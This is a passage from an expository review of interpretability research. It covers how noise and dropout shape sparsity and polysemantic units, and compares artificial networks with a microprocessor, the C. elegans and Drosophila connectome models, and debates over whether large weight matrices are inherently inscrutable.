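The sparsity mostly survived when the noise was removed later in training. Training one image classifier with noise reduced the share of active units from 66 to 45 per cent and raised accuracy slightly, from 93.4 to 94.3 per cent. Adding noise before each MLP block of a small three-block transformer reduced the shares of active units from 17, 18 and 30 per cent to 6, 2 and 13 per cent, with no significant loss of performance. In a convolutional network, however, accuracy on new images fell from 82 to about 62 per cent and did not recover,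 and the network was sparse only because many units had stopped responding to anything.

The effect of noise also depends on where it enters the network. When noise was injected only before the second or third layer of a three-layer network, the earlier layers learned very large weights. These made the activations so large that the noise hardly disturbed them, and a sparse code was unnecessary. Larger weights don't help against noise in the input, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

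According to the penalty formula, a network can reduce the effect of some kinds of internal noise by scaling up its activations. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. This reduces the unit's penalty to a hundredth for additive noise and a tenth for Poisson-like noise, but doesn't change it for multiplicative noise. If every layer is noisy, as in Qian and colleagues' networks, scaling up also amplifies noise from the layer before, because the incoming weights are larger.

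### Units that share features by chance

A sparse code can still have polysemantic units. Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that such units can arise even when there are more than enough units for each feature to have its own. They attribute this to chance overlaps at the start of training, which regularisation or noise in the units can make permanent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

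An earlier report by members of the same team, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process for an L1 penalty on the activations, without noise. At the start, random weights connect every feature weakly to every unit. The penalty pushes all the weights towards zero at the same rate, while learning strengthens the larger ones more, so each feature usually ends up on the unit where it happened to start strongest. With n features and m units, any two features have the same strongest unit with probability 1/m. The expected number of such collisions is

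n(n − 1)/(2m)

With 100 features and 1,000 units, about 5 collisions are expected, in which two features share a unit. In roughly half of these, the two features have weights of the same sign and interfere, so the unit stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output removes the negative signal, so the unit can keep representing both. Two or three polysemantic units are therefore expected to remain, even though the network has 900 more units than features. To make collisions unlikely, the network would need about as many units as the square of the number of features, or 10,000. Experiments with the small model roughly matched this prediction.

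A commenter objected that the training data never contained two features at once. If both features of a shared unit are present, their signals cancel and the network misses both, so training on such examples might well separate them into different units. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features seldom occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test how much this matters. The objection applies to the version with the L1 penalty and does not settle what happens with noise.

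This mechanism concerns how many features a unit represents, which is closer to interpretability than the number of active units. A unit that is active on 2 per cent of images may respond to one thing or to two unrelated things that each appear in 1 per cent. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training might remove polysemantic units, but they did not count features per unit, so their results don't contradict the mechanism.

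### Redundancy as protection

Coding theory gives another reason to expect noise to produce mixed units. Suppose a layer has to transmit two numbers, A and B, and one unit may fail. Giving each number two units of its own takes four units. Three are enough if they carry A, B and A + B, because later layers can work out a missing value from the other two. The layer needs one fewer unit because the mixed unit, A + B, serves as a backup for both numbers.

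Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply this reasoning to dropout. If a layer can carry an amount of information C, dropout silences a fraction D of the units in each of N layers, and the code has no redundancy, the information that remains is about

C(1 − D)ᴺ

A code that corrects errors at every layer can keep about C(1 − D), where D is the dropout rate. With 20 per cent dropout and ten layers, this is 80 per cent of C, compared with 11 per cent for a code without that correction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, likewise presents the idea that noise such as dropout leads to redundant representations as a hypothesis.

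Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in real networks by training image autoencoders with dropout rates from 0 to 80 per cent. They ranked the directions in activation space by how much of the variance each held. In a redundant code the units repeat each other's information, so a few directions hold most of the variance. Higher dropout generally concentrated the variance in this way. At 20 per cent dropout, a direction's variance was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth direction had about a tenth of the variance of the first. Recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques show a similar pattern.

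This is evidence of redundancy, but not of units that respond to unrelated features, because plain copies of the same signal would also concentrate the variance. A redundant code is also not necessarily harder to read. With more dropout, random weighted sums of a layer's activations captured more of the input's variation, which suggests that some broad properties of the input became easier to read from the layer as a whole. Marshall and Kirchner leave open whether noise helps an observer in this way. They scored verbal explanations of single units and of random mixtures of units in the language model GPT-2 XL, but they compared layers of one model without varying the noise.

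Sparse codes can also protect against noise. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) argues that they resist it better than dense codes if there are enough units, and reports that networks with sparse weights and activations were more robust to noise in tests on handwritten digits and spoken commands. Suppose each feature activates 20 of 10,000 units, chosen at random. Two features then share 0.04 active units on average. If noise silences half of a feature's units, the feature is still easy to identify from the remaining 10. But if the network stores 1,000 features, each unit belongs to about 20 × 1,000/10,000 = 2 unrelated ones, so a sparse code can resist noise and still have polysemantic units.

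The results for dropout seem to conflict. Qian and colleagues found that randomly silencing 5 per cent of activations made their networks modular. This fits their formula, because losing a unit causes an error as large as its activation, so the variance grows with the activation squared, as it does when α is 2. Marshall and Kirchner's argument implies that dropout should favour codes that spread information over many units. Both can be true if the redundancy lies within modules. Qian and colleagues' layers had 32 units for four functions, or eight per function if divided equally, so several units could carry the same signal without mixing it with the others. Networks should benefit more from sharing units between unrelated features, as in the unit for A + B, when units are scarce. Redundancy within modules would also fit the one network in Dreyer and colleagues' experiments where dropout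 made units both clearer and more redundant.

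## Brains, worms, a microprocessor and artificial networks compared

Many of the experiments described so far changed one property of a small network and kept the rest the same. Whole systems that already exist allow a different test. If researchers can't explain how a system works even though it has a certain property, that property is not enough by itself to make a system interpretable. But comparing two such systems can't show how much any one property contributes, because brains, chips and artificial networks differ in size, material, origin and much else.

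### Why artificial networks are easier to study than brains

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of artificial networks, listed six advantages he has over neuroscientists. Most concern the researcher's access to the network rather than its structure, though Olah does not sort them this way.

| Advantage of artificial networks | Access or structure |
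|---|---|
| Researchers can record every unit's response to any number of inputs, without recording noise | Access |
| They know the strength and sign of every connection | Access |
| Many units have identical weights | Structure |
| A program can create an input that strongly activates a chosen unit | Access |
| Researchers can remove units, set activations and edit weights | Access |
| Everyone can study the same network | Access |

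The first advantage is partly structural, because the units don't tire or change between recordings and usually have no intrinsic noise.

The clearest structural advantage of artificial networks is that units share weights. An image network applies the same detector at every position. On a 112 by 112 grid, one detector accounts for 12,544 units, but an observer has to understand it only once. Olah estimates that sharing often reduces the number of distinct units in early vision layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. He counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since many V1 neurons also do similar jobs for different parts of the visual field. But those neurons need not be exact copies, so an observer can't assume that understanding one is enough.

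Synthetic images, like those in the forced-choice test, help separate what a unit detects from what tends to appear with it. For example, images made for a dog-ear detector should show ears rather than whole heads. Neuroscientists can also synthesize images using artificial models of neurons, such as Lad and colleagues' digital twins. Olah warns that these images may contain things that activate the model but not the real neuron.

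His list therefore gives good reasons why research on artificial networks can move faster than neuroscience, but only weak evidence that the networks' structure is any clearer.

### A microprocessor under neuroscience's tools

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that offers almost complete access, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate the chip running video games.

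The chip is modular and deterministic, and it has only one type of transistor. It also has a known explanation, which many computer science students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by changing values in small stores called registers or by communicating with the outside. A separate unit does the arithmetic using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

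Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and searched the data for signs of this explanation. The table shows the results of the main methods.

| Method | Findings | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Groups that store values, invert signals or link registers to a shared line | Did not explain what the groups compute together |
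| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 that all three games need, 200 that two need and 186 that only one needs | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products that reveal little about the flow of information |
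| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | Missed the reverse link in *Pitfall* |
| Summarise all activity with six signals | The chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Did not explain how the chip processes instructions |

The second method, disabling transistors, can mislead even when the observation is correct. Jonas and Kording forced a transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Suppose a fault makes an adder lose the carry from the lowest binary digit. The sum of two odd numbers then comes out 2 too low, so 3 + 1 gives 2, while 4 + 3 still gives 7. If only *Donkey Kong* adds two odd numbers before its first frame, the transistor will seem specific to that game. An experimenter who could make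 the chip add chosen pairs of numbers would soon find that the fault affects any sum of two odd numbers.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge this limitation. They say that lesioning the chip would have been far more informative if they had also controlled which instructions it was running. They also think it would have helped to know in advance that processors contain adders, to use methods that search for hierarchies, or to combine data from several processors. They conclude that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches, not that they could not understand it at all.

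The study therefore shows that modules, a lack of noise and full access are not enough to understand a system with unsuitable tools, but it does not show that the chip is hard to interpret. A short, correct description of the chip exists, although engineers had it before they built the chip and did not have to discover it from recordings. Nobody measured how much work it would take someone who knew nothing about digital electronics to discover it that way.

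### Replies to the microprocessor study

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study lacked a theory of which structures do what, and that more data would not have helped. Engineers who analyse unfamiliar chips have such a theory. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites methods for extracting functional modules from a chip's wiring and for finding groups of wires that carry the digits of one number. People design chips from a limited set of familiar parts, which these methods can exploit. It is unclear what the equivalent set would be for a brain.

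An older thought experiment suggests that the scale of the intervention also matters. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly concludes that video output depends on the video card. The inference works because the damage affects a whole module and the symptom concerns that module's job. Jonas and Kording agree that removing an entire graphics chip might reveal its general function, but they don't consider locating a function the same as understanding how it works.

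*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires reverse engineering to produce a short, faithful description, which rules out storing a simulation of the entire system. By this standard, Jonas and Kording's simulator did not explain the chip, even though it could predict the effect of disabling any transistor.

Another objection is that chips are too unlike brains. Jonas and Kording point out that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and that brains evolved while a small team designed the chip. Lindsay considers artificial networks a better test of neuroscience's methods because their units add up weighted inputs, as neurons roughly do, and information is spread over many units. She cites several studies of these networks in which strong selectivity in single units mattered much less for performance than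 neuroscientists' emphasis on it would suggest, and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

The lesson may extend beyond brains. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of methods for studying single cells, compares research on gene regulation to the microprocessor study because biologists have collected a lot of data but often lack a satisfying explanation of the mechanism.

### How well a worm's wiring predicts its signals

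Researchers know the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* well, though its neural activity is noisy and they can't record it perfectly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the same neurons can be identified in every worm, and their connections are mostly the same too.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through this network. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded calcium levels, which reflect neural activity, in the other neurons of the head. They tested 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. Of these, 1,310 met strict statistical criteria for a direct or indirect connection.

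Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but a large fraction of these pairs reliably showed little or no response. To include indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses (contacts between neurons) and estimated its sign from gene activity. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the predictions of response size had an R² below zero, which is worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

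Two further tests helped to locate the problem. In one, the researchers kept the wiring but fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, which improved the agreement, though it remained poor. In the other, they repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release certain chemicals, such as neuropeptides, which spread through the surrounding fluid instead of crossing a synapse. The wiring predicted the mutants' signals better than those of ordinary worms, but still poorly.

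This suggests that some signals bypass the wiring. The neuron RID, for example, has few, weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Randi and colleagues identified 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way.

Other explanations account for part of the mismatch. Responses varied between trials and animals, sometimes even in sign, so no fixed prediction could have matched them all. The simulation may also have used wrong assumptions about timing or nonlinearity. But the weak responses between directly wired neurons and the strong responses to RID don't depend on the simulation. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them less active, so their signals may differ from those of ordinary worms.

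A small nervous system with known and consistent wiring can still be hard to predict. Much of the difficulty comes from limited access, since a wiring diagram doesn't reliably show the strength or sign of a connection. But a worm also differs structurally from an artificial network, where one unit can affect another only through operations that an observer can read in the model's code and weights. A worm's neurons can also influence each other without being connected, so even a perfect wiring diagram would be incomplete.

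A narrower model may do better if researchers fit it to more kinds of data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* focuses on a core group of neurons that control movement. Without a stimulus, the simulated neurons for forward movement settled at higher activity than those for reversing, which indicates a bias towards moving forward. The model also generated a map of responses to compare with Randi and colleagues' measurements.

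### A fly brain simulated from its wiring

A much larger brain has given more encouraging results. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. Incoming spikes raise or lower a neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses. The neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold; otherwise the voltage gradually returns to its resting level. The researchers used each neuron's predicted chemical transmitter to infer whether it excites or inhibits others. They took nearly all the other settings from earlier work, and the only free one was the effect of a single synapse.

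In every simulation with the fly's real wiring, activating the neurons that taste sugar sent a signal to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis for feeding. The signal reached MN9 in only one of 100 simulations with randomly shuffled connection strengths. The particular pattern of connections therefore mattered, not just the overall distribution of strengths.

A larger test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 would activate MN9, and when the researchers activated these types with light in real flies, 10 of them made the flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect, 4 did have one. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95 per cent. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. However,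 the model found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, all of which that rule would have missed.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and report an accuracy of 91 per cent, or 84 per cent without this screen. Some of the predictions were not obvious from the wiring diagram. For example, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron in a grooming circuit, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in flies.

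The simulation contains about 50 million synapses, too many for a compact description, but researchers can use it to find one. Shiu and colleagues found that 47 of the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar could activate MN9 by themselves in the model, and 14 of those were also necessary for a normal response. The model also suggests some functional modularity. The pathways for sugar and bitter tastes shared only two neurons, while those for sugar and water, which both encourage feeding, shared 250. These numbers depend partly on the model's assumption that neurons are silent until something activates them, which keeps the active groups small.

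The same assumption causes some of the model's errors. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect, so the model can't show how one neuron might act by releasing another from inhibition. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, and it failed to predict the role of a neuron that probably relies on them. Shiu and colleagues note that this failure is consistent with the results from the worm.

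The fly and worm studies tested different kinds of prediction, so their results don't show that the fly's brain is easier to interpret. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no predictions in two well-studied circuits that run from the senses to movement, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response for pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head. The worm's wiring also partly predicted which responses would be large, and the fly model might do just as badly on response sizes. Researchers would have to run the same test on both animals to separate the effect of the brain's structure from the difficulty of the question.

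### Are large matrices the best available option?

If access and tools explain much of the difference between these systems, replacing the matrices in today's AI models might not make AI easier to understand. 1a3orn argued this in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, against people who hoped for a more readable alternative.

The first is that, according to the post, general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals became more intelligent by adding neurons or packing them more densely, and neural networks soon overtook the systems produced by decades of work on other kinds of AI.

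The second step compares the networks known to be possible. In a brain, neurons fire at different times, and reading the strength of a single synapse can be a major task. In a network made of matrices, all the units in a layer update together, and anyone with the file can read the weights. 1a3orn therefore considers matrices by far the easiest known option to understand, while accepting that people can still improve them. Readable weights are a matter of access, as in Olah's list, but updating a layer's units together is a structural property that lets an observer follow a computation one layer at a time.

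1a3orn argues that transformers are hard to interpret mainly because of what they have learned. People can write about anything, so a model that predicts all kinds of text has to represent an enormous range of things. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any other type of system that predicted text as well as a transformer would also be hard to interpret at first.

This is plausible as a lower limit on the difficulty, but structure may still matter. The two skull networks draw effectively the same picture, yet one is much more orderly inside. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models also had smaller circuits than dense models with about the same loss. These systems are all far smaller than a modern chatbot, so they don't show how much a different structure would help in a model of that size.

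One reader, who had studied the brain for years, agreed that biological neurons are harder to interpret in detail than artificial ones but thought that brains are clearer at the level of whole systems. The substantia nigra is a module with a specific job, in much the same place across people and even species. Brains also can't easily move a function elsewhere, so the reader doubted that people could learn to hide their fear from implanted electrodes by shifting the activity to another region. The reader recommended keeping large matrices but connecting them in fixed ways, with narrow channels between them.

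Another participant objected that more intelligent animals seem to have more cortex, which is relatively flexible, so intelligence may limit how modular a system can be. The reader replied that the cortex's long-distance connections are largely fixed before birth and that recovery after a stroke mostly involves nearby neurons. Someone else pointed out that artificial networks also have fixed wiring and change only the strengths of their connections, yet can learn very different functions.

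Having the same modules in every individual saves work, because researchers can apply what they learn from one brain to the next. Copies of a released artificial network are identical, unlike any two brains, but a retrained network may organise the same ability differently. Knowing where something happens also doesn't explain how it works. The worm's neurons are the same in every animal, yet its signals are still hard to predict.

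LessWrong users resumed the debate in 2025, asking whether inscrutable systems had always been inevitable. The opening post discussed where an AI system would store a fact such as that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote down every such fact, the code would be too long to understand. If the system learned the facts, people might understand the learning method but not its results, as is already the case with language models. Replacing the weights with 175 billion arrows between unlabelled points would not make the model easier to understand.

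Some replies argued that only certain parts of a system need to be readable. An opaque world model might be acceptable if the system's goals and decision process were separate from it and had short descriptions. Participants noted that language models lack this separation because the same weights contain all of these parts. Another reply compared the problem to computer security, where engineers restrict how they write a program instead of trying to prove afterwards that an arbitrary program is safe.

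One participant thought full interpretability had never been possible, citing a 2006 proof by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Roughly, it shows that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. The proof limits how short the program can be, but not how well it can be organised. For example, a telephone directory can't be shortened much, but a reader can look up one number without understanding the rest. It is an open question whether a system as capable as a large language model could be organised so that people can examine it piece by piece, since nobody has built an equally capable alternative to compare it with.
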